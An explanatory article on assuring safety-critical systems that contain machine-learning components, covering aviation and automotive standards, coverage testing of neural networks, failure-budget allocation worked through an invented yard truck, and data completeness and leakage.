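# Testing, evaluating and assuring safety-critical systems that contain machine learning

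## Why learned components do not fit the usual safety methods

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill or injure people or destroy property, such as an aircraft's flight controls, a car's brakes, an infusion pump, or the emergency shutdown of a chemical plant. Engineers have long had methods for showing that such a system is safe enough to use, but they developed those methods for software that people write line by line. Some systems now also contain a learned component, whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from written rules. This component is usually a neural network, and it often handles perception, such as finding a runway in a camera image or a person in front of a vehicle. The older methods rely on several things that training does not provide, which causes most of the difficulty in approving these systems.

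### How engineers normally build and approve such systems

The usual safety methods begin with hazard analysis, in which engineers list what could go wrong and judge how likely and how bad each event would be. For a hypothetical automated truck that moves trailers around a freight yard, one hazard is that it drives at a person on foot and does not brake. Engineers then choose safeguards for each hazard and write requirements for each safeguard, which designers build to and testers test against.

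The more severe the effects of a failure could be, the more rigour the work needs. Aviation uses five assurance levels, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it would have no effect on safety. Analysts assign a level first to each function of the aircraft and then to the hardware and software that carry it out, taking backups into account. A higher level requires more reviews, tests and records.

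AVSI's *AFE 87 Final Report* (2020) describes how this scheme treats software differently from hardware. AVSI is a research cooperative, and Airbus, Boeing, NASA and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) contributed to the project. Analysts can assign a failure rate to a piece of hardware. They assign none to software and instead assume that the work done at the assigned level has removed any design error that could contribute to a hazard.

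Engineers often draw the process as a letter V. Down the left side, they break the requirements for the complete system into requirements for subsystems and then for single components. At the bottom, they build the components. Up the right side, they test the components, then the subsystems, then the complete system, each against the requirements at the same height on the left. The process includes both verification and validation. Verification means checking that a thing meets its specification, for instance that the yard truck brakes within the specified time after it detects a person. Validation means checking that the specification is right for its purpose, for instance that the specified braking time is short enough to protect the person.

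For traceability, engineers link every requirement to the code that implements it and to the test that checks it. They follow the links forward to confirm that every requirement has code, and backward to confirm that all code has a requirement. According to AVSI, this is how aviation supports two claims, that the software performs its intended functions and that it performs no others. Learned components weaken the second claim more than the first.

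Test and evaluation measures what a system does, such as whether the truck stopped short of a dummy at a particular speed and in particular light. Assurance is justified confidence, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use, so it needs an argument for why those trials represent years of work in the yard. Certification is an authority's formal acceptance of that argument. A system can do very well in tests and still have weak assurance because nobody can explain why the tests were representative. A system with decent evidence can also be impossible to certify if the authority has no agreed way of judging that kind of evidence.

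### What training does

A neural network passes numbers through layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and applies a fixed formula called the activation function. The program for this arithmetic is short, but the network's output for a given image depends on the weights. There may be millions of weights, and nobody writes them by hand.

In the commonest form, supervised learning, developers collect inputs x₁ to xₙ, each with its correct answer y. A training program then searches for weights w that make the average error small:

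(1/n) Σ L(f_w(xᵢ), yᵢ)

Here f_w(xᵢ) is the network's output for example i, and L is a penalty for the distance between that output and the correct answer. The program runs through the examples many times and slightly adjusts the weights after each batch. Developers hold back some data, called the "validation set", to choose between candidate networks, and more data for a final test. The name can be confusing because "validation" has a different meaning in the V-model.

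### The assumptions that fail

**The specification.** The V-model starts from written requirements, but nobody can describe what a person looks like to a camera in enough detail for a programmer to implement it. The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) treats the training examples as the specification of a learned component. This specification is always incomplete because no one can collect every possible input. Safety then depends on an assumption of smoothness, which means that if an input lies between two examples, the network's answer will lie between theirs. Some learning methods do not reliably behave that way.

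Training data can leave safety-critical behaviour undetermined. In *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications*, Cheng, Diehl and colleagues (2017) trained several networks on the same data to suggest motorway manoeuvres from 84 input values. After checking that the data contained no examples of a dangerous manoeuvre, moving left when another vehicle is there, they calculated the largest leftward speed each network could suggest in that situation. This maximum ranged from about 0.5 to 2.1 metres per second across five networks of different sizes, and not all the networks they trained could guarantee the safety property. AVSI also concluded, on general grounds, that with the technology of 2020 a training set was not an adequate substitute for a specification.

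An engineer can print out every weight in a network, but no single weight implements a requirement, and the full list does not describe the intended behaviour. Reviewers therefore cannot trace each weight back to a requirement. The National Academies give the example of a system for telling bears from dogs that turned out to rely on snow in the background. In hand-written code, a reviewer would have found a line that tested for snow and asked which requirement it served, but a network has no such line. Cheng and colleagues proposed tracing neurons to recognisable features instead, and reported that the available techniques achieved this only partially.

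Assessors of ordinary software aim to remove every design error that matters, but they know in advance that a learned component will still make mistakes. In Finding 3-1, the National Academies attribute the "significant error rates" of such components to incomplete sensing, such as a camera's inability to see behind another vehicle, and to the statistical nature of learning. Training minimises average error, so it tends to give up accuracy on rare cases to gain accuracy on common ones. Gaps in the data and wrong labels add errors. More data helps with some of these problems, but not with incomplete sensing.

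According to Finding 3-2, any decision based on the component's output involves uncertainty, so the rest of the system has to hedge against that uncertainty or act to reduce it. For example, a vehicle that cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead should slow down and approach with care, and at night it might turn up its headlights.

The usual safety assessment gives software no failure rate, so it has no place to record a learned component's error rate, which is too large to ignore. Engineers often run the same software on two computers so that the failure of one machine does no harm. This redundancy does not protect against a network's own mistakes, because two copies of the network make the same mistakes on the same input.

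The output of a learned component is not random, although descriptions of the field often suggest it is. The page for EUROCAE's *WG-114*, the European standards body's working group on AI, refers to "fundamentally non-deterministic qualities". *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, by Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer of Leonardo, Airbus and Collins Aerospace, describes the outputs as neither random nor unpredictable, because the model responds consistently to similar inputs. This second account seems better for a network with fixed weights, although changes to an input too small for a person to notice can sometimes flip the answer. The uncertainty is mostly about which inputs the network will get wrong and how often those inputs will occur.

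Developers train a network on powerful computers and then run it on a small processor in the aircraft or vehicle. The move can involve a different programming language, different arithmetic libraries and numbers stored with fewer digits. Engineers also move ordinary software between platforms, but they can check the ported program against its written requirements. With a trained network, they have to preserve the measured performance of one particular set of weights. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that engineers cannot confirm this from the individual hardware and software items, and have to assess it once the model runs inside the integrated system or software. Test results from the training computer therefore do not automatically apply to the deployed network.

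### Why structural coverage loses its force

Structural coverage, the share of a program's structure that the tests have exercised, is the standard measure of how thoroughly software has been tested. Its simplest form, statement coverage, reaches 100% when every statement has run at least once, as *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) defines it. For the most critical aviation software, the rules require a stricter form, modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), in which testers must show that each condition inside a decision can change the outcome by itself.

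Suppose the invented yard truck had a hand-written rule to brake if a person is ahead and the truck is moving, or if someone has pressed the stop button. The rule's three yes-or-no conditions have eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough for MC/DC.

| Person ahead | Truck moving | Button pressed | Brake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | no | yes |
| no | yes | no | no |
| yes | no | no | no |
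| yes | no | yes | yes |

The first two rows differ only in the person, the first and third only in the motion, and the last two only in the button. Coverage is useful mainly because it exposes code that never runs under tests derived from the requirements. When such code exists, either a requirement is missing or the code does something nobody asked for.

A neural network has hardly any decisions of this kind. Cheng and colleagues considered two cases. If the activation function is a smooth curve such as the arctangent, a neuron contains no branch, and one test input satisfies MC/DC for the entire network. If it is the popular ReLU function, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero, every neuron contains an if-then-else, and the number of branch combinations grows exponentially with the number of neurons. A network with 300 such neurons, the size of one experimental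 aircraft collision-avoidance network, has up to 2³⁰⁰ on-off patterns, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

That argument is less rigorous for ReLU than for arctangent. Read literally, MC/DC requires only that tests make each neuron both active and inactive at some point, which gives 600 goals for 300 neurons. But the combination of active and inactive neurons determines which calculation the network performs on a given input, so a tester who met all 600 goals would have learned little about the network's behaviour. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that in practice a single test case can produce 100% coverage, because every input exercises all the neurons to some degree.

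Researchers have tried to fix the measure. *Testing Deep Neural Networks* (2018) notes that a network's control flow does not represent what the network has learned, and proposes four criteria modelled on MC/DC. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025) lists well over a dozen others published since 2017, most of them based on which neurons the tests activate and how strongly.

*Quantitative Projection Coverage for Testing ML-enabled Autonomous Systems* (2018) raises a basic objection to the whole family. Programmers give each condition in hand-written code a meaning, but nobody can dictate what a neuron means, so covering neurons is unlikely to bring much direct benefit. The paper instead measures coverage over divisions of the input space.

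The newer criteria also have technical problems. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, examined a leading criterion called NLC and found that it violates monotonicity, the principle that adding a test should never lower the score. The score can also depend on the order of the tests. NLC may still be useful for finding interesting inputs, but a score that can fall when tests are added is a poor basis for deciding when to stop testing.

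### Frozen models and models that keep learning

In offline learning, developers train the model and freeze its weights before putting it into use. In online learning, the weights keep changing during use. This is attractive where conditions vary, but it undermines the test evidence because the model in use soon differs from the tested one.

AVSI listed the problems with aircraft systems that keep learning in service. Operators lose configuration control, meaning the record of exactly which version is flying. New behaviour can appear without a safety review. The system may no longer behave as it did in the crew's training, and the model may learn the wrong thing. AVSI recommended collecting data in service, retraining the model on the ground, repeating verification and validation, and only then releasing the new frozen version.

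Almost all present approval routes assume a frozen model, and aviation regulators and standards bodies state this assumption explicitly. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) will at first accept only offline supervised learning, and that the FAA separates "learned" from "learning" AI and will begin with the former. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) outlines a draft standard with the same limit, which also excludes anything above assurance level C. The draft's first issue also leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, even though developers can run the trial and error in a simulator and freeze the result.

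A frozen model stays the same while its surroundings come to differ from the training data, a problem known as distribution shift. The National Academies stress that many of these systems work in open worlds, where new kinds of vehicle or object keep appearing, and that data collection and retraining must therefore continue.

### The 2021 Statement of Concerns

Aviation's standards bodies have formally described the mismatch between existing standards and machine learning. A joint committee on AI, formed by SAE International and EUROCAE in 2019, published its first document on 30 April 2021, as AIR6988 at SAE and ER-022 at EUROCAE. SAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) reviews the existing standards for software, hardware and whole systems and assesses whether they are compatible with typical machine-learning development. EUROCAE's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical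 Safety-Related Systems Statement of concerns* (2021) was announced as a gap analysis of "how and why existing standards cannot be reliably used".

The committee's later summary, in slides from SAE International and EUROCAE, contrasts conventional engineering with machine learning. Conventional engineers start from knowledge they can state as requirements, and they produce designs that people can read and audit, with source code that traces to functional needs. Machine-learning developers start from data, and people cannot directly understand the resulting design or trace its details directly to functional needs. Bezzecchi and colleagues add further concerns from the same document, including whether the training data are sufficient and how to connect a component with probabilistic performance to the deterministic equipment around it.

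Warwick reported in *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI* that the existing standards had been judged inadequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems and that the industry would need new means of compliance. A year earlier, AVSI had called the existing standards necessary but insufficient. They still govern the ordinary code and hardware that surround a learned component.

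The committee then drafted ARP6983 / ED-324 to fill the gap. Its W-shaped process adds a second V for the learning, an idea from a 2020 report by EASA and the company Daedalean. In August 2025 the committee was aiming to publish the standard in June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), released in June 2026, still listed ED-324 as under development.

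## Turning a hazard into a requirement that can be tested

Whichever standard applies, engineers first have to decide what the learned component must achieve. "Detect pedestrians reliably" is too vague to test. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the safety work behind BMW's first system that lets a driver look away from the road in motorway traffic jams. The paper gives a more exact requirement: the car must detect a pedestrian within 50 metres and locate them to within one metre. No learned component will meet that requirement every time, so engineers also have to specify how often it may fail and in what conditions. They work out the permitted failure rate from the harm a failure could do.

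### The function and the operational design domain

The worked example is the yard truck, which is invented, as are all its numbers. Its intended function is to move trailers between the gate and the loading docks and to stop before it reaches any person in its path. A camera feeds a learned person detector, and a separate laser scanner can also trigger the brakes. An encounter is one occasion when the truck must brake for a person.

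The wording of the function matters because analysts later look for departures from it. Werling and colleagues give the example of potholes under ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for faults in electrical and electronic systems. If the function's definition does not require the car to adapt its speed to a bad road surface, driving fast over potholes is not a malfunction, and no safety requirement about potholes follows. Similarly, if the yard truck's definition mentioned only "pedestrians", analysts could overlook the mechanic crouching beside a trailer.

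Engineers then write down the operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which the system has to work. The standard ISO 34503 (ISO, 2023) provides a hierarchy of these conditions for automated vehicles and a format for recording them. According to *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026), the most widely adopted structure comes from the PEGASUS project and has six layers. For the yard truck, the layers might be as follows.

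| Layer | Yard truck (invented) |
|---|---|
| Road geometry | Paved yard, slope of at most 3% |
| Road furniture and rules | Marked lanes, speed of at most 4 metres per second |
| Temporary changes | Parked trailers in marked bays, no building work |
| Moving objects | Trucks, forklifts, people standing, walking or crouching |
| Environment | At least 20 lux at ground level, rain up to 5 mm per hour, no snow or fog |
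| Digital information | Yard map less than 24 hours old |

A tester can measure or check most of these entries on the day of the test. "Good visibility" would be too vague, since two testers could disagree about whether a wet evening qualified. *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language* (2025) adds that engineers should be able to trace each parameter back to its source and forward to the tests that use it, and assess the safety effect of any change.

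The table describes the yard, but the detector receives only pixels. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) cites work on camera-guided aircraft landing that translates the domain of the whole system into image characteristics. For the truck, 20 lux would become a range of brightness and contrast. The translation is never complete, for the same reason that nobody can write the detector's full specification.

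### Finding the hazards

In a functional hazard assessment, aviation analysts ask what would happen if each function were lost or malfunctioned, and grade the severity of the worst credible effect. That grade sets the highest acceptable probability of the failure.

Systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA) is based on the idea that unsafe interactions can cause an accident even when no component has failed, according to the method's handbook, quoted in *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025). Analysts list the losses they want to prevent, draw the control structure (who or what gives commands to what), look for unsafe control actions, and then work out how each could happen.

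*Hazard Management in Robot-Assisted Mammography Support* (2026) lists the ways a control action can be unsafe. A controller may give a command when it should not, fail to give one when it should, give one too early or too late, or apply one for the wrong length of time. If the truck's controller omits the brake command, the truck keeps driving towards a person, and if it applies the command too briefly, the brakes release while the person is still there. Braking hard when nobody is there is also unsafe, because a following forklift could run into the trailer.

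The method helps most with the truck's timing. At 4 metres per second, the truck travels 2 metres during a half-second delay in the computer and brakes, then another 4 while braking at 2 metres per second squared, so it needs 6 metres to stop. If a person steps out from between two parked trailers 3 metres ahead, the truck will hit them even if the detector reports them at once and the brakes work. A lower speed beside parked trailers would help, but a better detector would not. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes this kind of repair as a part of the method in which engineers revise the controllers and repeat the analysis on the changed design.

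The same arithmetic determines how early the detector must report a person. With a 2-metre margin added to the 6 metres, it must do so by the time the truck is 8 metres away, and a later report counts as a miss.

### Breaking the domain into scenarios

The National Academies recommend a scenario catalogue, which divides the operating domain into a set of situations meant to be exhaustive. A self-driving car's catalogue might include a right turn across a pedestrian crossing, with particular weather and parked vehicles. For each scenario, designers specify how much training data the component needs and how that data must vary. They also set stricter error targets where a mistake would do more harm. The targets depend partly on whether it costs less to collect more data or to handle the component's errors elsewhere in the design. The National Academies also suggest having several teams write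 the requirements independently and treating close agreement as a sign that the requirements are valid.

*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) separates two kinds of condition that a catalogue can easily mix up: those that describe the driving situation, such as waiting to turn left while a car approaches, and those that affect only how well the detector works, such as lighting, rain or the colour of the other car. This separation lets analysts work out from vehicle dynamics which sequences of errors would cause a crash, and then measure how often the detector produces such a sequence in each kind of light or weather.

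### Allocating the failure budget

Suppose the yard's operator decides that the truck may strike a person at most 10⁻⁷ times per hour, or once in ten million hours. Encounters occur once per 100 hours, and the two figures are linked by a simple product:

strikes per hour = encounters per hour × probability that braking fails in an encounter

| Step | Yard truck (invented) |
|---|---|
| Acceptable rate of striking a person | 10⁻⁷ per hour |
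| Rate of encounters | 10⁻² per hour |
| Budget for the whole braking chain | 10⁻⁷ ÷ 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵ per encounter |
| Share of the detector's misses that the scanner also fails to catch | 10⁻² |
| Budget for the detector | 10⁻⁵ ÷ 10⁻² = 10⁻³ per encounter |

The learned component now has a testable requirement: within the stated domain, the detector may fail to report a person by the 8-metre mark in no more than 1 in 1,000 encounters.

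Each input to this calculation needs its own evidence. If people crossed the truck's path once every 10 hours instead of every 100, both budgets would shrink tenfold. The scanner's figure has to hold for the people the detector misses, which depends on how independent the two devices are. The calculation also assigns the whole allowance to missed detections, whereas a real analysis would reserve some for other causes, such as worn brakes or people who step out too close to the truck.

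Redundancy makes such budgets reachable. Werling and colleagues illustrate this with a car that has a camera, a lidar (a laser sensor that measures distance) and a radar, and brakes if at least two of the three detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 example encounters, the sensors miss the pedestrian 0, 1 and 2 times respectively. Allowing for the limited data, their estimated failure probabilities are 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002, and the chance that at least two miss the pedestrian is about 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter. Three sensors that each fail in roughly 1 in 1,000 encounters therefore nearly meet the yard truck's budget for the whole chain, but only if they fail independently.

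Existing car standards give little help with turning a hazard into a testable requirement. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise from the limits of a system's perception and decisions rather than from a fault. Werling and colleagues find it vague on how to derive a performance figure for a component from a risk limit for the whole vehicle. ISO/PAS 8800, the newer guidance on AI in road vehicles, assumes this has already been done.

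### The aircraft emergency-braking case

Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, continues the allocation down to a single neural network. The example system detects No Entry signs while an aircraft taxis and warns the crew when they approach a prohibited area. It can also brake automatically, but Pai analyses only the warning. Pilots already look out for the signs, so the hazard assessment classifies a failed warning as MINOR, with a limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour. An earlier study used a fault tree, a diagram of how component failures combine to cause a system failure, to allocate 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to signs that the learned component misses. Halving this for an average of two signs per flight gives 2 × 10⁻⁴ per taxi operation.

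The network has little more than a second to detect a sign. The aircraft taxis at up to 30 knots (about 15.4 metres per second), and the system has to detect signs from at most 85 metres away. The pilot takes 3 seconds to react and braking slows the aircraft at 6 metres per second squared, so reacting and stopping use about 66 of those metres. The system works on 12 images and confirms a sign if the network finds it in at least 6 of them, so it fails if the network misses the sign in 7 or more.

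If the network misses the sign in each image with probability p, independently of the other images, the probability of failure is

P(fail) = Σ C(12, i) pⁱ (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways of choosing i images from 12. This equals 2 × 10⁻⁴ when p is about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement a little tighter, at 0.1. Recall, the share of images containing a sign in which the network finds it, must therefore be at least 0.9. A limit of 2 failures in 10,000 for the system has become 1 miss in 10 for the network. From the gap between 0.1 and 0.124, Pai also derives a minimum of 26,393 independent samples.

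Pai corrects the earlier study on two points. The study's fault tree treated a missing alert as a loss of the function, although an alert can be missing while all the equipment is working. The study also allowed a miss rate of up to 0.19 per image, using a Poisson approximation with little justification. Pai's figures leave out false alarms and assume that nothing else at the airport looks like a No Entry sign. Pai concedes that ignoring false alarms makes the requirements too optimistic.

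### Why accuracy per image is not failure per encounter

The formula assumes that images are independent, but successive video frames are not. Pai acknowledges this and defends the assumption for setting the requirement, but not for verifying that it is met.

Correlated misses can make the system fail far more often than the formula predicts. Suppose glare or dirt makes the network miss one sign in ten in all 12 images, while it finds every other sign every time. Recall is still 0.9, so the network meets its requirement, but the system now fails at one sign in ten, 500 times the allowance of 2 × 10⁻⁴. If the misses were independent, the formula would give about 5 × 10⁻⁵ at the same recall, roughly a quarter of the allowance. Pai's claim that the requirements meet the safety target "by construction" therefore holds only if testers also check the requirement on failures per taxi operation directly,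 with real sequences of images. Pai does ask for verification on correlated data.

*How Does Perception Affect Safety* (2023) is less careful. It assumes that frames are independent and treats recall as the probability of detection in each one. In simulations of one vehicle following another, *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found that the length of the gaps in detection affected collisions much more than the overall detection rate did. A vehicle with a poor detection rate could still avoid a crash if the gaps were short.

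Counting errors per image can also overstate the danger, because many errors do no harm. Salay and colleagues analysed a car braking for a stopped car ahead. At 10 frames per second, braking has to lapse for 5 frames before a crash can follow, and the tracking software keeps tracking the stopped car until the detector has missed it 9 times in a row. A crash therefore requires the detector to miss the car in at least 14 frames. A lidar detector called PointPillars missed the car ahead in 5.2% of frames in ordinary scenes and 4.5% in crowded ones. Allowing for sampling error, Salay and colleagues calculated that the probability of a dangerous run of misses was at most 1.15 × 10⁻⁵ in ordinary scenes and 2.06 × 10⁻³ in crowded ones.

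The crowded scenes look far worse even though their measured miss rate was slightly lower. The test had only 67 crowded frames, against 1,479 ordinary ones, so the allowance for sampling error was much larger. Both bounds also assume that misses are independent. Salay and colleagues accept that this assumption fails for an unusual-looking car, because a detector that misses it once will probably keep missing it.

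The kind of error also matters. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) groups errors by their effect on the vehicle. Some errors in speed or distance therefore count alongside missed objects, because they also make a dangerous situation look safe. If the yard truck's detector places a person at 20 metres when they are 7 metres away, that error should count as a miss in the safety count.

### How requirements go wrong

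A system can't clearly fail a requirement whose domain is vague. If the truck's domain were defined only as "normal weather", its developers could dismiss any miss in drizzle as outside the domain. Precise limits help only if the system can detect when it has crossed them. The National Academies point out that a vehicle may need computer vision to check for fog or failing light, and that this check will also make mistakes.

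A detector can meet a target set only as an average and still fail often in some conditions. Suppose 5% of the yard truck's encounters happen after dark, when the detector fails in 1 of every 50, and it never fails by day. Its average failure rate is 1 in 1,000, which meets its budget. If the truck moves to a night shift, the detector will fail 20 times as often as the budget allows.

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, found a similar effect in recorded data. They had a lidar detector discard its least certain detections, and chose the cut-off using clear-weather data so that wrong detections would make up at most 10% of those kept, averaged over frames. The share was 9% in clear weather but 17% in rain. A common summary score for how well the uncertainty values separate right from wrong detections rose slightly, from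 0.844 to 0.856, so relying on that score would have missed the increase in errors. The rainy recordings came from different places with different traffic, so rain may not be the only cause. When they counted whole recordings instead of correlated frames, they had too few to show that the detector met any of their stricter targets, even in clear weather.

Missing scenarios are the hardest fault to find, because nobody can list every situation in an open domain. *Assessing the Completeness of Traffic Scenario Categories for Automated Highway Driving Functions* (2025) notes that descriptions built from experts' tags cannot reveal kinds of scenario the experts never thought of. It also reviews a method that estimates how many recorded scenarios would make it likely that every category has appeared, but the estimate depends on an assumed probability for an unseen category. Pooling data widens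 the search, and *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) describes how the European SUNRISE project connects separate scenario databases for this purpose.

Salay and colleagues instead reserve part of the risk budget for unlisted hazards. They suggest basing the size of this reserve on a US catalogue of pre-crash situations that covers 99.4% of reported light-vehicle crashes, which would leave 0.6% of the budget for unlisted hazards. But the catalogue records crashes by human drivers, and a learned component may fail in situations that people handle easily.

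## Collecting and controlling data across the system's life

The yard truck's detector now has a failure budget, but its developers still have no written description of a person, so they use training examples instead. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, treat data as an encoding of the component's specification, and their AMLAS method makes data management a separate safety stage just before training. A missing or wrong example therefore does the same damage as a missing or wrong clause in a written specification, but a reviewer is much less likely to notice it.

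In Finding 3-4, the National Academies include the amount of training data and its "dimensions of variability" in the specification, and call for new tools to help engineers write that specification.

### Data requirements

Engineers start from the operational design domain, and the data must vary every condition in it that can change the camera image. For the yard truck, these conditions include light from 20 lux upwards, rain up to 5 mm per hour, and people who stand, walk or crouch. Engineers also have to add conditions that the domain table leaves out, such as clothing and how much of a person a trailer hides.

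A checkable requirement might be that the dataset contain at least 200 encounters with crouching people after dark, involving at least 20 different people. The unit is encounters rather than images because a four-second encounter recorded at 10 frames per second produces 40 nearly identical images.

The National Academies suggest starting with a small round of data collection and training to find out how much the inputs vary, how noisy the sensors are and how often the people labelling the images make mistakes. They add that a function that checks whether the truck is still inside its domain needs examples from just outside it, such as light fog. Developers also need data to calibrate the detector's confidence values, so that detections with a stated confidence of 90% are right 90% of the time. Calibration takes comparatively little data, but the data must closely match the inputs the system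 will receive in use.

### Collecting and labelling

An encounter happens once per 100 hours, so a truck working 4,000 hours a year would record only 40. The developers would have to stage most of their examples, with a human driver in control and dummies or staff at a safe distance. The team knows exactly where the person was in a staged encounter, but the stand-ins tend to look alike. If they all wear the same orange vest, the detector may learn to recognise the vest instead of the person.

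Annotators then draw a box around each person and assign a class. For the truck, they also need each person's distance from it, because reporting a person after the 8-metre mark counts as a miss. According to the National Academies, the usual labelling faults are missing boxes, badly placed boxes and wrong classes.

To measure label error, a second annotator can relabel a random sample without seeing the original labels, and a third can settle disagreements. If this finds 20 errors in 1,000 labels, the estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.2% to 3.1%. That rate might be acceptable in training data, but it is far too high for testing whether the detector misses fewer than 1 person in 1,000. Checking every apparent miss by hand would help only partly, because if the annotators and the detector all overlook a mechanic crouching in shadow, the test records no miss.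 This is a good reason to stage test encounters too.

### Completeness and representativeness

A dataset is complete if it covers every part of the domain, and representative if it covers those parts in the same proportions as they occur in use. The table shows both properties for an invented set of 4,000 yard-truck encounters.

| Condition | Share of encounters in the yard | Encounters in the dataset | Share of the dataset |
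|---|---|---|---|
| Day, standing or walking | 90% | 3,400 | 85% |
| Day, crouching | 5% | 400 | 10% |
| Dark, standing or walking | 4.5% | 200 | 5% |
| Dark, crouching | 0.5% | 0 | 0% |

If each row needs at least 200 encounters, three of the four rows pass and completeness is 75%. One measure of representativeness is half the sum of the differences between the two percentage columns:

½ × (5 + 5 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 5.5%

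Only 5.5% of the data would have to move to another row for the proportions to match exactly. The dataset is quite representative by that measure, but it has no examples of people crouching in the dark.

The two properties also conflict. A dataset that exactly matched the proportions of real encounters would need 40,000 encounters to include 200 from the last row. Developers therefore collect a larger share of rare cases than occurs in real encounters. To get a failure rate for the whole yard, testers then multiply each row's failure rate by that row's share of real encounters and add the results.

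The yard shares are estimates, and a survey done in summer would understate the hours of darkness. Adding factors also makes the table unmanageable. Six factors with four values each give 4,096 combinations, so engineers may settle for covering every pair of values, which takes 240 entries.

### What the MLEAP project measured

EASA lists the completeness and representativeness of data among the main challenges in its *guidance for Level 1 & 2 machine learning applications*. It also commissioned a two-year project, MLEAP, from Airbus Protect, the French metrology laboratory LNE and the software company Numalis. The final report, EASA's *Machine Learning Application Approval* (2024), gives the contractors' views. They tried methods on photographs of aircraft damage, recordings of air traffic control speech, and the tables used by ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for drones.

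The most directly useful result came from searching for combinations of recorded attributes with few samples. In the speech data, the least common combinations of gender and accent were women with Italian, Portuguese and Chinese accents. A tester can then measure the transcriber's errors for those speakers. The method depends on good records, but many speakers had no recorded role, and the damage photographs came with too little information for it to work.

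The researchers also applied a checklist from the software industry group BSA, which compares a dataset with the population the system will serve. For ACAS Xu, they divided the distance between two aircraft into four risk classes. About 95% of the 94.4 million table entries fell into the "safe" class, above 2,000 feet, and none fell between 1,001 and 2,000 feet. The researchers attributed this to their own arbitrary boundaries but kept them, arguing that classes must come from expert knowledge of the task and not from the data under examination. The rows of the yard truck's table must also come from expert knowledge, because a team that redraws them after seeing the counts can make any dataset look complete.

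Entropy, which measures how much information an image contains, was harder to interpret. It averaged about 7 bits in the damage photographs and peaked near 8. The researchers concluded that the images were simple because they compared these values with theoretical limits of about 20 and 24 bits, derived from the number of pixels. But if they calculated entropy in the usual way, from 256 levels of brightness, the limit is 8 bits and the images come close to it.

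The researchers took their neuron coverage results as a hint that the lightning-damage sets represented one another well. This is very weak evidence because the test set contained three photographs.

The EASA project concluded that data quality management is immature. None of the methods it tried could measure completeness or representativeness on its own, and all needed expert interpretation. The researchers advise combining several methods, some before training and some after, and suggest that regulators could reasonably start by asking developers to document which method they chose and why. They also note that a developer with an unrepresentative dataset can narrow the domain instead of collecting more data. For example, the yard's operator could ban work on foot near moving trucks after dark.

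### Independent test data and leakage

The National Academies recommend that a separate verification and validation team write its own data requirements and collect its own data. If the yard truck's developers never thought of people crouching in the dark, a test set drawn from their own recordings would leave them out too. Separation also stops developers from tuning the detector to the test. A team that tries 50 versions on the same test set and keeps the best will probably choose one whose score was partly luck, so the testers should hold the data and use it sparingly.

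Leakage occurs when information from the test data gets into training, which inflates test results. Suppose the developers shuffle all the truck's video frames and use 80% for training. Each encounter supplies 40 frames, so every test frame almost certainly has near-identical neighbours in the training set. A detector could then score almost perfectly by memorising scenes and still fail to detect people in new ones.

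Keeping all the frames of an encounter in one set removes the worst of this overlap. The same mechanic, in the same overalls, could still appear in both sets on different days, so a stricter split keeps each person, day or yard in one set. The right split depends on what the developers want to claim about the system. The National Academies report that medical imaging systems trained at a university hospital often do worse at hospitals with a different mix of patients. A test set from the same hospital would not reveal that drop, even if the developers separated the patients carefully.

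In the EASA project, the Cleanlab tool found near-duplicates in all three sets of dent photographs: 143 of 3,659 training images, 15 of 1,044 validation images and 5 of 522 test images. These counts show some loss of variety, but they don't measure leakage, which depends on how many test images have near-duplicates in the training set.

Leakage also affected the project's search for wrong labels. The researchers used Cleanlab, which flags a label when the trained model confidently predicts a different one. It flagged none in the small test set, so they also ran it on the training and validation images, where it flagged three labels that turned out to be correct. The researchers attributed these false alarms to leakage, since the model had already learned from the flagged images. Cross-validation would have avoided this by training the model several times, each time leaving out a different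 part of the data for checking, but the researchers could not retrain the model.

### Estimating how much data a target needs

A learning curve plots a component's performance against the amount of training data. Developers train the same model on, say, a quarter, half and all of their data and measure the error each time on separate data. The curve often follows a power law:

error(n) ≈ c + a × n⁻ᵇ

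Here n is the number of training examples, a and b describe how fast the error falls, and c is a floor that more data cannot lower.

Suppose the yard truck's detector misses 4% of people after training on 1,000 encounters and 2% after training on 4,000. The error halves each time the data quadruples, so b is 0.5 if the floor is zero. The detector's budget is 0.1%, a twentieth of the present error. Reaching it would take 400 times as much data, or 1.6 million encounters. Collecting that many is impractical, and extrapolating so far beyond the measurements would be unreliable anyway.

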